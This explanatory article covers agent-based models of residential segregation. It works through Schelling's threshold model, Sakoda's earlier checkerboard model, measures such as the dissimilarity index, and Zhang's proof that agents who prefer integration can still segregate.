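# How individual preferences add up to outcomes nobody wanted: evidence from agent-based social simulations

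## What does it mean for a collective outcome to be one that nobody wanted?

An agent-based social simulation is a computer model of many people, each following a simple rule and using limited information. The computer runs the rules repeatedly, and the researcher records the resulting pattern. *Agent-Based Modeling in Social Science, History, and Philosophy* (Klein, Marx and Fischbach 2018) describes the method as common and well established in the social sciences and some of the humanities. Much of the method's reputation rests on findings of an *aggregation effect*, a collective result that many individual choices produce together and that differs from what the individuals were aiming at. In the best-known case, simulated people who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, but who do not want to be too small a minority in it, can end up living apart.

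The same thing can happen at a party. Suppose most of the guests like mixed company, and a guest leaves a group only when more than 60 per cent of it is of the opposite sex. *Party*, a small simulation that comes with the free modelling program NetLogo, uses this rule, with the percentage set by the user. It draws on a 1978 book by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Say four men and six women are talking in the kitchen, and five men and four women by the window. Everybody is comfortable. Then one man in the kitchen goes home. Women now make up 67 per cent of the kitchen group, so the three remaining men move to the window. The window group is now 67 per cent men, so its four women move to the kitchen. This leaves ten women in the kitchen and eight men by the window.

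The guests stop moving once everyone is comfortable again. None of them set out to divide the party by sex, and each would have stayed in a group that was half men and half women. A late arrival would probably conclude, wrongly, that the men and women did not enjoy each other's company. Schelling (1971) wrote in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the article that made the housing case famous, "Inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." The puzzle is how individual choices that look harmless add up to an arrangement that nobody chose. Whether anything is wrong with that arrangement is also less obvious than it seems.

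### The terms

An *agent* is one simulated person, here one guest. Its *rule* determines what it does in each situation. Each guest leaves a group when more than 60 per cent of its members are of the opposite sex. This is a *threshold rule* because it amounts to wanting at least 40 per cent of the group, oneself included, to be of one's own sex, and not caring about anything beyond that.

*Utility* is a number for how much an agent likes its situation. A guest who enjoys a balanced group twice as much as an all-male one might have a utility of 1 in the first and ½ in the second. The philosopher Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a long history of these models, translates the threshold rule into the same language. If *s* is the share of one's own group and *θ* the threshold, then in the simplest version

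u(s) = 1 if s ≥ θ, and u(s) = 0 if s < θ.

Every place at or above the threshold is equally good and every place below it equally bad.

A *best response* is a move to the place that gives the agent the highest utility as things stand, chosen without looking ahead. A guest makes a best response when she compares all the groups in the room and joins the one she likes most, without considering who is about to leave it. Schelling's agents instead went to the nearest place that was good enough, but they didn't anticipate what the others would do either.

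An *equilibrium* is an arrangement in which no agent can do better by moving alone. The divided party is an equilibrium because a woman who walked back to the window would be alone among eight men. Calling an arrangement an equilibrium doesn't imply approval. In *Thomas C. Schelling*, the blogger rcjames15 quotes a passage from Schelling's 1978 book, which points out that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, but nobody would say the man is all right.

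An *externality* is an effect of one agent's move on others that the mover does not take into account. The man who went home changed the kitchen for three other men and had no reason to think about it. Externalities drive the whole process. In Zhang's (2004) mathematical treatment of Schelling's model, one person's move creates externalities that induce other people to move, and their moves do the same.

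*Noise* is the part of an agent's choice that its modelled preference does not determine. For example, a guest drifts into a group he likes less because the food is there. The more noise there is, the more often agents move to places they like less.

### How a simulation runs

As the modeller Joshua Epstein puts it, researchers use all such models to ask how local interactions among many different, independent agents, with no central direction, could generate a regularity we observe. To answer this, a researcher has to settle five things, and Schelling settled all of them in his simplest experiment, which he did by hand on paper.

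Schelling went down a column of random digits, writing a star for each odd digit and a zero for each even one, until he had a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each standing for a person. Because the placement was random, any order that appeared later must have come from the rules. The discontented people then moved one at a time, from left to right. Anyone whose surroundings had improved by the time his turn came stayed put, and anyone who became discontented during the round waited for the next one.

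The process stopped when everybody was content, which on this line took two rounds. Schelling warned that this may never happen. In the party example, suppose one woman is in a room of men who stand in groups of two or more, with no empty corner where she could stand alone. The men never mind her, but every group she joins is at least two-thirds male, so she keeps moving forever. Researchers therefore usually set a maximum number of steps as well. When the agents' choices contain noise, so that movement never quite ends, they run the model for a long time and average over the later part.

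A single run is weak evidence, since the pattern might be an accident of how the line was first arranged. Schelling repeated the exercise with other random digits and then, on a checkerboard, with other orders of moving. Changing the order altered the particular outcome a good deal but hardly affected its general character. Modellers look for this stability across runs, and a computer lets them check thousands of runs, where Schelling could do only a handful.

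The last step is to decide what to measure. Judging by eye is unreliable because random patterns contain clumps. Schelling showed his readers a random board first so that they could see how easy it is to find "segregated areas" in one.

### Three kinds of unwanted outcome

"Nobody wanted it" can mean three things, and the divided party could be an example of any of them, depending on what the guests like.

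The outcome may be *merely unplanned*, meaning that nobody aimed at it but everybody is content with it. At the party under the threshold rule, a guest whose only demand is not to be in too small a minority has a utility of 1 in either a mixed or a single-sex group, so the division makes nobody worse off. Schelling's everyday example is marriage. When a short man marries a tall woman, the match somewhat affects how height varies in the population, but the couple did not marry for that purpose and have no reason to regret it.

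The outcome may be *wasteful*, meaning that another possible arrangement would make everybody better off. Suppose that each guest has a utility of 1 in a roughly balanced group, ½ in a group of their own sex, and 0 when badly outnumbered. Two groups of four men and five women would give everybody 1. The divided party gives everybody ½, and it lasts because the first guest to cross the room would drop to 0. *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, gives Schelling's example of holiday cards, in which people send cards to those they expect to hear from, everybody hates it, and no individual can break the cycle. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling said that ice-hockey players might all wish to be compelled to wear helmets, which they would not do on their own.

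The outcome may instead be *lopsided*, with some people gaining and others losing. If the women at the party prefer the company of women and the men prefer a mixed group, the division gives the women what they like and the men what they don't. Mixing the groups again would do the reverse, so no arrangement pleases both. Calling the division bad overall requires weighing the gains and losses of different people, which is a further judgement that cannot be drawn from the simulation.

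These distinctions determine what would count as a remedy. Guests at a wasteful party would all vote for a host who made them mix, but at a lopsided party that host would favor some guests over others. At a merely unplanned party no guest would have a complaint, though an outsider might. For example, a city whose residents are all content to live apart may still have unequal schools, which the model leaves out of the residents' utilities. The online notebook *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model for showing that individual actions can lead to social outcomes "which nobody wants". That is too strong for agents who follow the threshold rule, because they neither want separation nor mind it.

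The final pattern is also not enough to determine which of the three it is, because two models can produce identical maps even if agents end up worse off in only one of them. A threshold is enough to run the simulation, because it determines who moves. To tell a harmless outcome from a wasteful one, the researcher must also specify how much the agents like each situation above the threshold.

In *Tipping Points*, an introduction to Schelling's article, the economist Young places the article in a much older line of thought about spontaneous order that includes David Hume and Adam Smith. Those writers held that institutions such as markets and legal systems can arise without a designer and often work better than designed ones. Schelling accepted that order can arise this way but was wary of the claim that it often works better. He cautioned against assuming that an unseen hand separates people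 in a way that matches some collective preference, because economists know many large-scale results, such as depressions and inflations, that do not reflect any general desire for lower incomes or higher prices.

### Two measures of separation

In these models, *segregation* means that agents have many more neighbours from their own group than random placement would give them. The term doesn't imply that anyone intended this outcome.

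The *average share of like neighbours* suits a simulation, where every agent has its own surroundings. For each agent *i*, count the like neighbours *l* and all neighbours *n*, leaving out empty places, and average the ratio over all *N* agents:

S = (1/N) Σ lᵢ/nᵢ.

An agent with four like neighbours out of five contributes 0.8 to the average. That average is meaningful only in comparison with the value expected under random placement. On Schelling's random checkerboard, where the two groups were nearly equal in size, zeros had on average 53 per cent like neighbours and stars 46 per cent, so a figure near one half there means no segregation. If one group makes up nine-tenths of the population, its members will have about 90 per cent like neighbours under random placement.

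The *dissimilarity index* suits real cities, where the data come by district. According to the US Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns*, it is the most widely used measure of how evenly groups are distributed, and it runs from 0 (complete integration) to 1 (complete segregation). If district *i* has *aᵢ* members of group A and *bᵢ* of group B, and the city has *A* and *B* in total, then

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|.

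Take a city of three districts with 100 people in each group:

| District | Group A | Group B | Share of all A | Share of all B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Centre | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| South | 10 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The differences add up to 1.2, so D = 0.6, which means that 60 per cent of group A would have to change district for every district to have the same mix. If 60 people from group A move from North to South, each district becomes half A and half B, but North shrinks from 80 people to 20 and South grows from 80 to 140. Green makes the same observation about a five-district example in *The Dissimilarity Index* and works out the alternative, in which households swap homes and every district keeps its size. Here that would take 30 people from each group.

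The Census Bureau's isolation index is similar to the like-neighbour share but uses districts. It is the average, over the members of a group, of that group's share in their own district. For group A in the example it is 0.7 × 70/80 + 0.2 × 20/40 + 0.1 × 10/80, or about 0.73, against 0.5 if the city were evenly mixed. Unlike the isolation index, the dissimilarity index does not depend on the relative size of the groups, which makes it more convenient for comparing cities. But it does depend on where the district lines run. D is 0 if the whole city is one district and 1 if every house is its own district.

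### Where the models came from

Schelling worked out his models in *Models of Segregation*, a May 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. A short article followed that year, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1971. Most readers know the abridged account in his 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. He acknowledged that organised discrimination and income differences also separate people, and that individual choice might rank only third behind them as a concern.

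James Sakoda, a Japanese American social psychologist, put two groups on a checkerboard and let them move before Schelling did. He described the model in an appendix to the doctoral dissertation he deposited at the University of California in 1949. The dissertation was about Minidoka, one of the camps in which the United States government held Japanese Americans during the Second World War, where Sakoda had been both an inmate and a paid, covert field researcher. In the model, red and black checkers on a six-by-six board step towards the nearest piece of their own colour and away from pieces of the other, until no piece gains by moving. Based on the surviving evidence, Hegselmann dates the idea to Sakoda's stay at Harvard in the spring of 1948.

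Sakoda published a computerised and more general version in 1971, in the first issue of the same journal, one issue before Schelling's. Each agent has a positive, neutral or negative attitude to its own group and to the other. It adds up its attitudes to everyone on the board, giving less weight to those further away, and moves to the best square within reach. Hegselmann shows that Schelling's model is, in a qualified sense, a special case of Sakoda's. Google Scholar lists two citations of Sakoda's article in its first ten years, while Schelling's became the most cited in the journal's history. Hegselmann finds no misconduct behind the difference. Anyone could play Schelling's version with coins on a sheet of paper, whereas Sakoda's needed a computer, and Schelling was already an eminent strategist whose work drew attention.

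Sakoda's checkerboard model came before Schelling's. But in the run Sakoda named "segregation", the agents like their own group and dislike the other, so they get what they wanted when they separate. Schelling gave his agents much milder demands, and his version became the standard example of an outcome nobody aimed at because the agents separate more than those demands require.

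## How do tolerant agents produce a segregated city?

Schelling published two versions of his model, one on a line and one on a checkerboard. Most later work uses the checkerboard.

### The rules on the checkerboard

Schelling's 1971 board had 13 rows and 16 columns. He placed 138 agents on it at random, in two groups of nearly equal size, and left the other 70 squares empty so that agents could move. An agent's neighbours were the agents on the eight squares around it, so an agent at the edge of the board or beside an empty square had fewer than eight.

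An agent moves if its share of like neighbours is below the threshold. It goes to the nearest empty square where the share would meet the threshold, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

Schelling mostly used a threshold of one half on his board, but he also allowed one third in his later accounts (Pancs and Vriend, 2003, *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*). Researchers now often use 30 per cent. An agent with eight neighbours then needs three of its own group, since two would be only 25 per cent (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012, *Segregation That No One Seeks*).

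The choice between 30 per cent and one third makes no difference. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) proves that, for a given starting board and sequence of random numbers, the outcome changes only in steps as the threshold rises. An agent has at most eight neighbours, so the share of them who are like it can take only certain values. None of these lies between 2/7 and 1/3, so both thresholds produce exactly the same moves.

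### Most agents are content at the start

Suppose all eight squares around an agent are occupied, and each neighbour is equally likely to belong to either group. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns, which divide up as follows:

| Like neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

An agent with eight neighbours and a 30 per cent threshold is discontent if fewer than three of them are like it. On a random board, where each neighbour is equally likely to be of either type, the chance of that is (1 + 8 + 28)/256 = 37/256, or about 14 per cent. With a 50 per cent threshold the agent needs four like neighbours, and the chance of having fewer is 93/256, or about 36 per cent. Most agents are therefore content with a random board under either threshold.

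Empty squares change these figures a little. An agent with seven neighbours still needs three like itself to reach 30 per cent, and it falls short 23 per cent of the time. An agent with six neighbours needs only two and falls short 11 per cent of the time. On Schelling's own board, with the 50 per cent threshold, 43 of the 138 agents (31 per cent) were discontent at the start.

The board would change very little if those agents could move without affecting anyone else, but every move alters two neighbourhoods. The mover's old neighbours from its own group now have one fewer neighbour of their kind, and its new neighbours from the other group live beside one more outsider. Either change can push a content agent below its threshold.

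### A chain of moves on a small board

A board has eight agents of each kind, X and O, and four empty squares, marked by dots. The threshold is 30 per cent. At the start only the X at b2 is discontent, because just one of its seven neighbours is an X.

```
Start          Move 1         Move 2
  a b c d e      a b c d e      a b c d e
1 X O O X X    1 X O O X X    1 . O O X X
2 O X O X X    2 O . O X X    2 O . O X X
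3 O O . X X    3 O O X X X    3 O O X X X
4 . . . O O    4 . . . O O    4 . X . O O

Move 3         Move 4         Move 5
  a b c d e      a b c d e      a b c d e
1 . O O X X    1 . O O X X    1 . O O X X
2 O . O X X    2 O . O X X    2 O . O X X
3 O O X X X    3 O O X X X    3 O O X X X
4 O X . . O    4 O . X . O    4 O O X . .
```

**Move 1.** The X at b2 has two empty squares within two steps. At b4 all its neighbours would be Os, but at c3 two of its five neighbours would be Xs, so it moves to c3. This makes two content agents discontented. The X at a1 has lost its only like neighbour. The O at d4 had one like neighbour out of three, which was enough, and now has one out of four, which is too few.

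**Move 2.** The X at a1 skips b2 and a4, where it would be too heavily outnumbered, and moves to b4, where one of its three neighbours is the X that moved first.

In move 3, the O at d4 finds too few Os around c4, so it moves on to a4. This leaves the X at b4 with one like neighbour out of four and the O at e4 with none.

**Move 4.** The X at b4, which has only just arrived, moves again, one square to the right.

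**Move 5.** The O at e4 crosses to b4, and everybody is content.

Four agents moved, and three of them had been content at the start. The average share of like neighbours rose from 56 to 78 per cent, and the number of agents with no neighbour from the other group rose from two to seven. Every O now lives on the left and every X on the right, although any of them would have accepted a neighbourhood that was two-thirds the other group.

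Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, call this chain reaction "Schelling's avalanche" and trace it to the few agents who are discontent at the start, so it needs enough of those agents to get going. *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) describes a version where each agent looks at the 24 squares around it. A random board stayed random at thresholds up to 7/24, stalled partway to segregation at 8/24 and segregated from 9/24 upwards. If all 24 squares are full, about 1 agent in 90 is discontent at the start at a threshold of 7/24, and about 1 in 13 at 9/24.

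### The same process on a line

The line version came first, in 1969, and it has no empty squares. In the row of 35 stars and 35 zeros from the previous section, each agent looks at the four neighbors on either side and wants at least four of the eight to be like itself. A discontented agent moves to the nearest point between two others that meets this demand, and the gap it leaves is closed.

The chance of starting out discontented is again 93/256, so the expected number is just under 13 in each group. Schelling's row had 12 discontented stars and 14 discontented zeros. After they had taken their turns, eight other agents had become discontented, and once those eight had moved, everyone was satisfied. The line then consisted of six blocks, of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 agents. On average, 81.5 per cent of an agent's neighbours were like itself. Counting itself, each agent had wanted its own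 group to outnumber the other by at least five to four in its surroundings, and the average agent ended with a majority of more than five to one.

Blocks of five would have been enough to satisfy every agent. The blocks grew larger because a discontented agent can settle only where at least four of its eight nearest neighbors belong to its own group, and a random row has few such spots. Agents from all along the line move to the same spots, which Schelling called growth nodes, and each arrival makes the spot acceptable to more agents of the same group.

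Mathematicians have since proved results about lines of this sort, mostly with the ends joined into a ring. *The Math of Segregation* (2013), by Brian Hayes in American Scientist, describes a study by Christina Brandt and three colleagues. Their agents look *w* places to each side and want at least half of those neighbors to be from their own group. Pairs of discontented agents from opposite groups swap places. A run of *w* + 1 like agents can never break up, because even the agents at its ends have enough neighbors of their own group. With Schelling's four places to each side, that is the run of five. These runs grow until they meet runs of the other group, so the size of the final blocks depends on how far agents look and not on how many people live on the ring.

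George Barmpalias and two colleagues worked out what happens at other thresholds. Below about 0.353, the ring barely changes. Between 0.353 and one half, it segregates, typically into longer blocks than at one half, even though the agents require fewer neighbours of their own type. At one half, small blocks form early in many places and stop one another from spreading. Agents with lower thresholds in this range start fewer blocks, so each block has more room to grow.

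The two-dimensional board is harder to analyse mathematically, but it behaves similarly. For thresholds below one half, *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) traces the single-group areas to rare patches where, by chance, one group heavily outnumbers the other at the start. The single-group areas spread outwards until they meet areas of the other group.

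### How far the separation goes

Runestone Academy's *Segregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a run on a 100 by 100 grid with a threshold of 30 per cent. The average share of like neighbours rises from 50 per cent to 65 per cent after two steps and 76 per cent after ten. With a threshold of 40 per cent, it levels off at about 82 per cent, and most agents have no neighbour from the other group. NetLogo's own version of the model ends at about 70 per cent with a 30 per cent threshold.

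When agents on Schelling's checkerboard moved if fewer than half their neighbours were of their own group, the share of same-group neighbours rose from about 50 per cent to between 80 and 83 per cent. The separation was even stronger when he moved the same agents in a different order.

His result for "about one third" was much weaker, with fewer than 60 per cent like neighbours at the end. That seems to conflict with the newer runs, but his rule was milder than the label suggests. Agents needed one like neighbour if they had four or fewer neighbours and two if they had five or more, so an agent with eight neighbours was content with 25 per cent. This probably explains much of the difference, because segregation sets in when agents with eight neighbours need three like neighbours instead of two. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), on a nearly full grid agents who tolerate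 five unlike neighbours out of eight still segregate, while agents who tolerate six stay mixed. Of the 256 possible arrangements of like and unlike neighbours around an agent, only 9 have fewer than two like neighbours, while 37 have fewer than three.

Schelling gave three reasons why segregation climbs so quickly as the threshold rises from about 35 to 50 per cent. At a higher threshold, more agents are discontent at the start. Each mover looks for a place with more of its own group, so it becomes a like neighbour to more agents. Each move also upsets more of the agents who had been content, and the three effects multiply one another.

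### When the threshold is too high

Stronger demands produce sharper separation, but only up to a point. In the NetLogo version that the American Scientist article describes, a threshold of about 75 per cent produces one large region of each colour, with a band of empty squares between them. At higher thresholds, the agents move constantly and the colours stay mixed, which the article calls "integration that everyone hates".

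The table of patterns shows why. On a random board, an agent that needs six like neighbours out of eight finds them 14 per cent of the time (37 in 256), and an agent that needs seven finds them 3.5 per cent of the time (9 in 256). In this version a discontented agent jumps to any empty square, whether or not the square suits it, so nearly everyone is jumping at once. An agent that lands somewhere suitable soon loses it because neighbours keep leaving and strangers keep arriving, so no patch lasts long enough to grow.

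Under Schelling's own rule, agents move only to squares that satisfy them, and the same demands lead to a different failure. Boke and colleagues found that there are almost no satisfactory squares to move to. Too few agents can move to set off a chain of moves, so the board freezes close to its random starting arrangement with most agents discontent. Both failures disappear if agents will move to a square that is better than their present one, even if it doesn't satisfy them, because they can then move towards their own group in stages.

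### Mixed boards that would satisfy everyone

Some integrated arrangements also meet the agents' demands. If the two groups alternate like the colours of a chessboard, an agent in the interior has four like neighbours out of eight, an agent on an edge two out of five, and an agent in a corner one out of three, all above a threshold of 30 per cent. Schelling noted that alternating two-by-two blocks also give everyone in the interior an even mix. On the line, strictly alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone.

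The agents hardly ever reach a fully integrated pattern in which everyone is content. Muldoon and colleagues describe such boards as rare, and nearly impossible to reach through the agents' own moves.

A random start is almost never one of them. If each agent has an 86 per cent chance of being content, the chance that 100 agents all are is about one in six million. (That treats the neighbourhoods as independent, which they aren't quite, since they overlap.)

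Agents also move in only one direction, from places with too few of their own group to places with enough. When an X moves away from an O, each has one fewer unlike neighbour. An agent with enough like neighbours stays where it is, however many it has. When Schelling also gave agents an upper limit on like neighbours, a mixed pattern emerged, but only after many more moves.

Mixed patterns are also fragile. In the chessboard pattern, an agent on a side of the board that loses one like neighbour is left with one out of four and has to move, so a single departure can start a chain of moves. A segregated board can easily absorb a departure because most agents have far more like neighbours than they need. Segregation is also hard to undo because, as at the divided party, nobody gains by crossing over alone, and agents in the model can't arrange to cross together.

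### In what sense did nobody want it?

Under the threshold rule, the segregated board is merely unplanned, like the divided party. Every agent ends with a utility of 1, whereas about one in seven had a utility of 0 on the random board, so the moves improved matters by the agents' own standard. Surprisingly, agents who needed only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like them ended up with 70 per cent or more.

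Schelling saw that agents might still care about the mix of their neighbours once they had enough of their own kind. He considered the case where people on the line don't want to be in the minority but do like a mixed neighbourhood. Only 40 of the 70 ended up in one, and the other 30 had no neighbour from the other group. An agent who wanted a few unlike neighbours could move to the edge of its own block but would not go past it, so the blocks would stay as they were.

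## What happens when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood but dislikes being outnumbered?

Agents who follow a threshold rule lose nothing when the board segregates, because they don't mind separation. Suppose instead that every agent likes an even mix best but, if it can't have one, would rather be in the majority than in the minority. Agents with this *asymmetric preference* still end up living apart, even though they would all prefer the mixed neighbourhood they could have had.

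*Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (Zhang, 2004) proves, for a version of Schelling's checkerboard with black and white agents, that neighbourhoods can segregate even when everyone prefers a mixed one. The preference has some basis in surveys. *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2011) cites a 1990s study of several US cities in which half of the black interviewees found an evenly mixed neighbourhood most attractive. Of the white interviewees, 60 per cent felt comfortable with a neighbourhood that was one-third black, and 45 per cent were willing to move into one. White interviewees were less keen on mixing than the model's white agents, so the model is, if anything, too favourable to integration.

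### A peak in the middle

Say an agent has 2n neighbours, of whom s belong to its own group. Zhang gives it the utility

u(s) = Z·s/n if s ≤ n,

u(s) = (2Z − M) + (M − Z)·s/n if s > n,

with Z > M > 0. Z is the utility of an even mix and M is the utility of having only like neighbours. Having no like neighbours is worth 0. The simulations use Z = 1 and M = 0.6, which with eight neighbours gives:

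| Like neighbours | Unlike neighbours | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent with one like neighbour fewer than an even mix loses 0.25, while an agent with one more loses only 0.1.

### How two agents trade homes

Zhang's board has no empty squares, so agents can move only by trading homes. Opposite edges of the board join, so every agent has eight neighbours. In each period the computer picks two agents at random from different neighbourhoods, and they consider a swap. Only swaps between a white and a black agent change the pattern.

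The two agents consider the sum of their utilities, so if one would gain more than the other would lose, the gainer pays the loser to agree. Zhang assumes that they can always settle on a payment and that bargaining costs nothing.

Suppose a white agent has six black neighbours and two white ones, and a black agent has six white neighbours and two black ones. If they swap homes, each has six like neighbours and two unlike ones, and each agent's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The board then has eight fewer pairs of unlike neighbours.

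Suppose a white agent has seven like neighbours and would prefer a more mixed area. Swapping homes with a black agent who has five white neighbours and three black ones would raise the white agent's utility from 0.7 to 0.9. But the black agent would then have only one like neighbour, and its utility would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Because the white agent would gain 0.2 and the black agent would lose 0.5, the white agent would not be willing to pay enough to persuade the black agent to move.

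Payments do make some other swaps possible. Suppose a white agent has five white neighbours and a black agent has two black neighbours. If they swap, the white agent will have six white neighbours, which lowers its utility from 0.9 to 0.8, and the black agent will have three black neighbours, which raises its utility from 0.5 to 0.75. The black agent can pay the white agent more than the 0.1 it loses and still gain. The white agent then moves from a nearly balanced neighbourhood to a whiter one, and the payment leaves it better off.

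Agents don't always make the swap that the table favours. Each also attaches a random value to each home, which may stand for things like schools and crime, or for plain misjudgement. If a swap would change the pair's total utility by Δ, the probability that they make it is

P(swap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

β sets how much the neighbours' colour counts relative to the random part, so a high β means little noise. At β = 0, every proposed swap has a 50 per cent chance of happening. As β grows, the agents come closer to always making swaps with a positive Δ and never making those with a negative Δ. At β = 10, the value in most of Zhang's runs, the first pair above (Δ = 0.6) trades 99.8 per cent of the time, and the second pair (Δ = −0.3) still trades about 5 per cent of the time. Zhang calls a swap like the second a "mistake", though the agent may have a good reason for it that the model leaves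 out.

### Why every profitable swap separates the groups

The first swap raised the agents' utility and removed unlike pairs from the board. The second would have lowered their utility and added unlike pairs. Zhang goes through the possible kinds of swap and proves that this pattern always holds. You can also see it by looking at one home at a time.

A swap changes who lives in a home but leaves the neighbours as they were. If the agent who leaves had s like neighbours there, the agent who arrives has 8 − s. The utility enjoyed in that home therefore changes by u(8 − s) − u(s), and the number of unlike pairs around it changes from 8 − s to s:

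| Like neighbours of the agent who leaves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in utility at that home | +0.6 | +0.45 | +0.3 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.45 | −0.6 |
| Change in unlike pairs around it | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |

The two rows change in proportion, and each unlike pair that a swap removes adds 0.075 to the combined utility of the two agents who trade, wherever they live on the board. The total effect of a swap is the sum of the entries for the two homes. For the second pair above, the entries for 7 and 3 add up to −0.3 in utility and +4 in unlike pairs.

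In general, u(2n − s) − u(s) = M(n − s)/n, and so

Δ = (M/2n) × (the fall in the number of unlike pairs).

A swap that leaves the two agents better off overall always lowers the number of unlike neighbouring pairs on the board, and a swap that raises that number always leaves them worse off overall. Game theorists call a quantity like this a *potential function*, a single number for the whole arrangement that changes in proportion to the gain of whoever moves. Researchers can track this number instead of following thousands of separate decisions. If agents mostly make swaps that leave them better off overall, the number of unlike pairs mostly falls.

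An agent can gain by moving to a more mixed area, as the second white agent would have. But in this model no partner ever makes the trade worthwhile, because the partner would have to move the other way, down the steep side of the curve.

The formula for Δ contains M but not Z, so how much the agents like an even mix doesn't change the probability of any swap. Suppose they like it ten times as much, with Z = 10 and M still 0.6. In the first swap, each agent now goes from 5 to 5.3, and the pair gains 0.6, as before. In the second, the white agent would gain 4.7 and the black agent would lose 5, a joint loss of 0.3, also as before. A stronger liking for the even mix adds the same amount to one partner's gain from moving closer to it as to the other's loss from moving away.

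Zhang's result requires M, the difference in utility between living among only like neighbours and living among only unlike ones, to be greater than zero. In other words, agents must prefer all-like to all-unlike neighbourhoods. If they disliked both extremes equally, M would be zero, and so would every entry in the utility row of the table. Each swap would then have a one-in-two chance of happening, and the groups would stay mixed at random.

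The straight lines in the utility function make this cancellation exact. Zhang also tried curved functions in simulations, and the groups still separated as long as agents were happier in a majority than in a minority.

### Why the best arrangement comes apart

In the chessboard pattern every agent has an even mix of neighbours and so a utility of 1, the highest possible. The pattern is also an equilibrium, because no swap would make a pair better off. Zhang started a run from this pattern on a 100 by 100 board, with β = 10. Small single-colour patches soon appeared. In the long run the black and white agents separated almost completely, and the border between them shrank towards its shortest possible length.

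The first swap on the chessboard leaves the two movers as well off as before but makes their neighbours worse off. When a black and a white agent consider trading places, each would again have four like neighbours, so Δ = 0 and they swap half the time. Around the home where a white agent has replaced a black one, four black agents now have three like neighbours instead of four, and four white agents have five. The black agents lose 0.25 each in utility and the white agents 0.1 each, 1.4 in all. The same happens around the other home, so the swap imposes an externality of 2.8 on sixteen neighbours.

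The damage then creates swaps that benefit both agents. One of the black agents with three like neighbours can trade with a white agent near the other home who also has three. Each ends up with five, which raises their utility from 0.75 to 0.9. At β = 10 they make the swap 95 per cent of the time. That swap upsets the balance for more bystanders, some of whom can now gain from trading too. There is no comparable incentive in the other direction, because the agents who made the first swap would gain nothing by undoing it.

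Once the groups have separated, it's much harder to start mixing them again. If a black agent deep in the black area traded places with a white agent deep in the white area, neither would have any like neighbours. Both agents' utility would fall from 0.6 to 0, and at β = 10 such a pair agrees to swap about once in 163,000 times. Agents would most like a half-and-half neighbourhood, but they can find one only along the border. Elsewhere they must choose between living entirely among their own group and entirely among the other, and they prefer their own. As under the threshold rule, they can't arrange to cross together, which economists call a coordination failure.

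### The arrangement that is hardest to leave

The chessboard and the fully segregated board are both equilibria, and so are many other arrangements, such as alternating stripes two rows deep. A typical agent in the striped arrangement has five like neighbours and a utility of 0.9, and no pair of agents can improve on it. Knowing that nobody wants to leave an equilibrium isn't enough to predict which one agents will end up in.

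Zhang uses the idea of *stochastic stability*, which the game theorists Foster and Young introduced in 1990, and which Young had already applied to agents swapping places on a ring. With a little noise, agents sometimes make swaps that don't benefit them, so the board eventually leaves every equilibrium and later returns to it. Some equilibria break down after one or two such swaps, while others need a long run of them, which is very unlikely. As the noise gets smaller, the board spends nearly all its time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave. These are the stochastically stable arrangements, and they aren't necessarily good for the agents.

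The potential function identifies which they are. Take two boards, A and B, that differ by a single swap, and let the move from A to B be worth Δ to the pair. The formula for the swap probability makes that move e^(βΔ) times as likely as the move back. In the long run the board passes from A to B as often as from B to A, so it must spend e^(βΔ) times as long in B. Since Δ is proportional to the fall in unlike pairs, the same reasoning can be carried from swap to swap across all possible boards. If ρ is the number of unlike pairs, then for any two boards x and y

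(time in x) / (time in y) = e^(−(βM/2n)(ρ(x) − ρ(y))).

With β = 10, M = 0.6 and eight neighbours, the factor βM/2n is 0.75, so a board with ten fewer unlike pairs than another occurs about 1,800 times as often. As β grows without limit, the share of time spent on boards with the fewest unlike pairs, which are fully segregated, approaches 100%.

This happens only when the noise is low. There are far more mixed arrangements than segregated ones, and at high noise their number outweighs the advantage that each segregated arrangement has over each mixed one. The neighbourhood also has to be small compared with the city. If every agent counted the whole city as its neighbours, all arrangements would have the same number of unlike pairs, and none would last longer than another.

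The 2011 article defines an equilibrium's resistance to *tipping*, the drift from one equilibrium to another through a build-up of unprofitable swaps. Zhang measures resistance by how quickly the board returns to the equilibrium on average, and proves that it equals the share of time the board spends there. In one run, a 30 by 30 board started from stripes two rows deep, with 1,260 pairs of unlike neighbours. Nothing changed for a while, because any swap between agents of different colours would have left them worse off. Then several unprofitable swaps happened before the agents could reverse them, and the number of unlike pairs rose to 1,359. By then many pairs of agents could gain by swapping, so the number fell steeply and the board segregated. Two solid bands of colour on a board of that size have only 180 unlike pairs, so returning to the stripes would take a very long series of unprofitable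 swaps.

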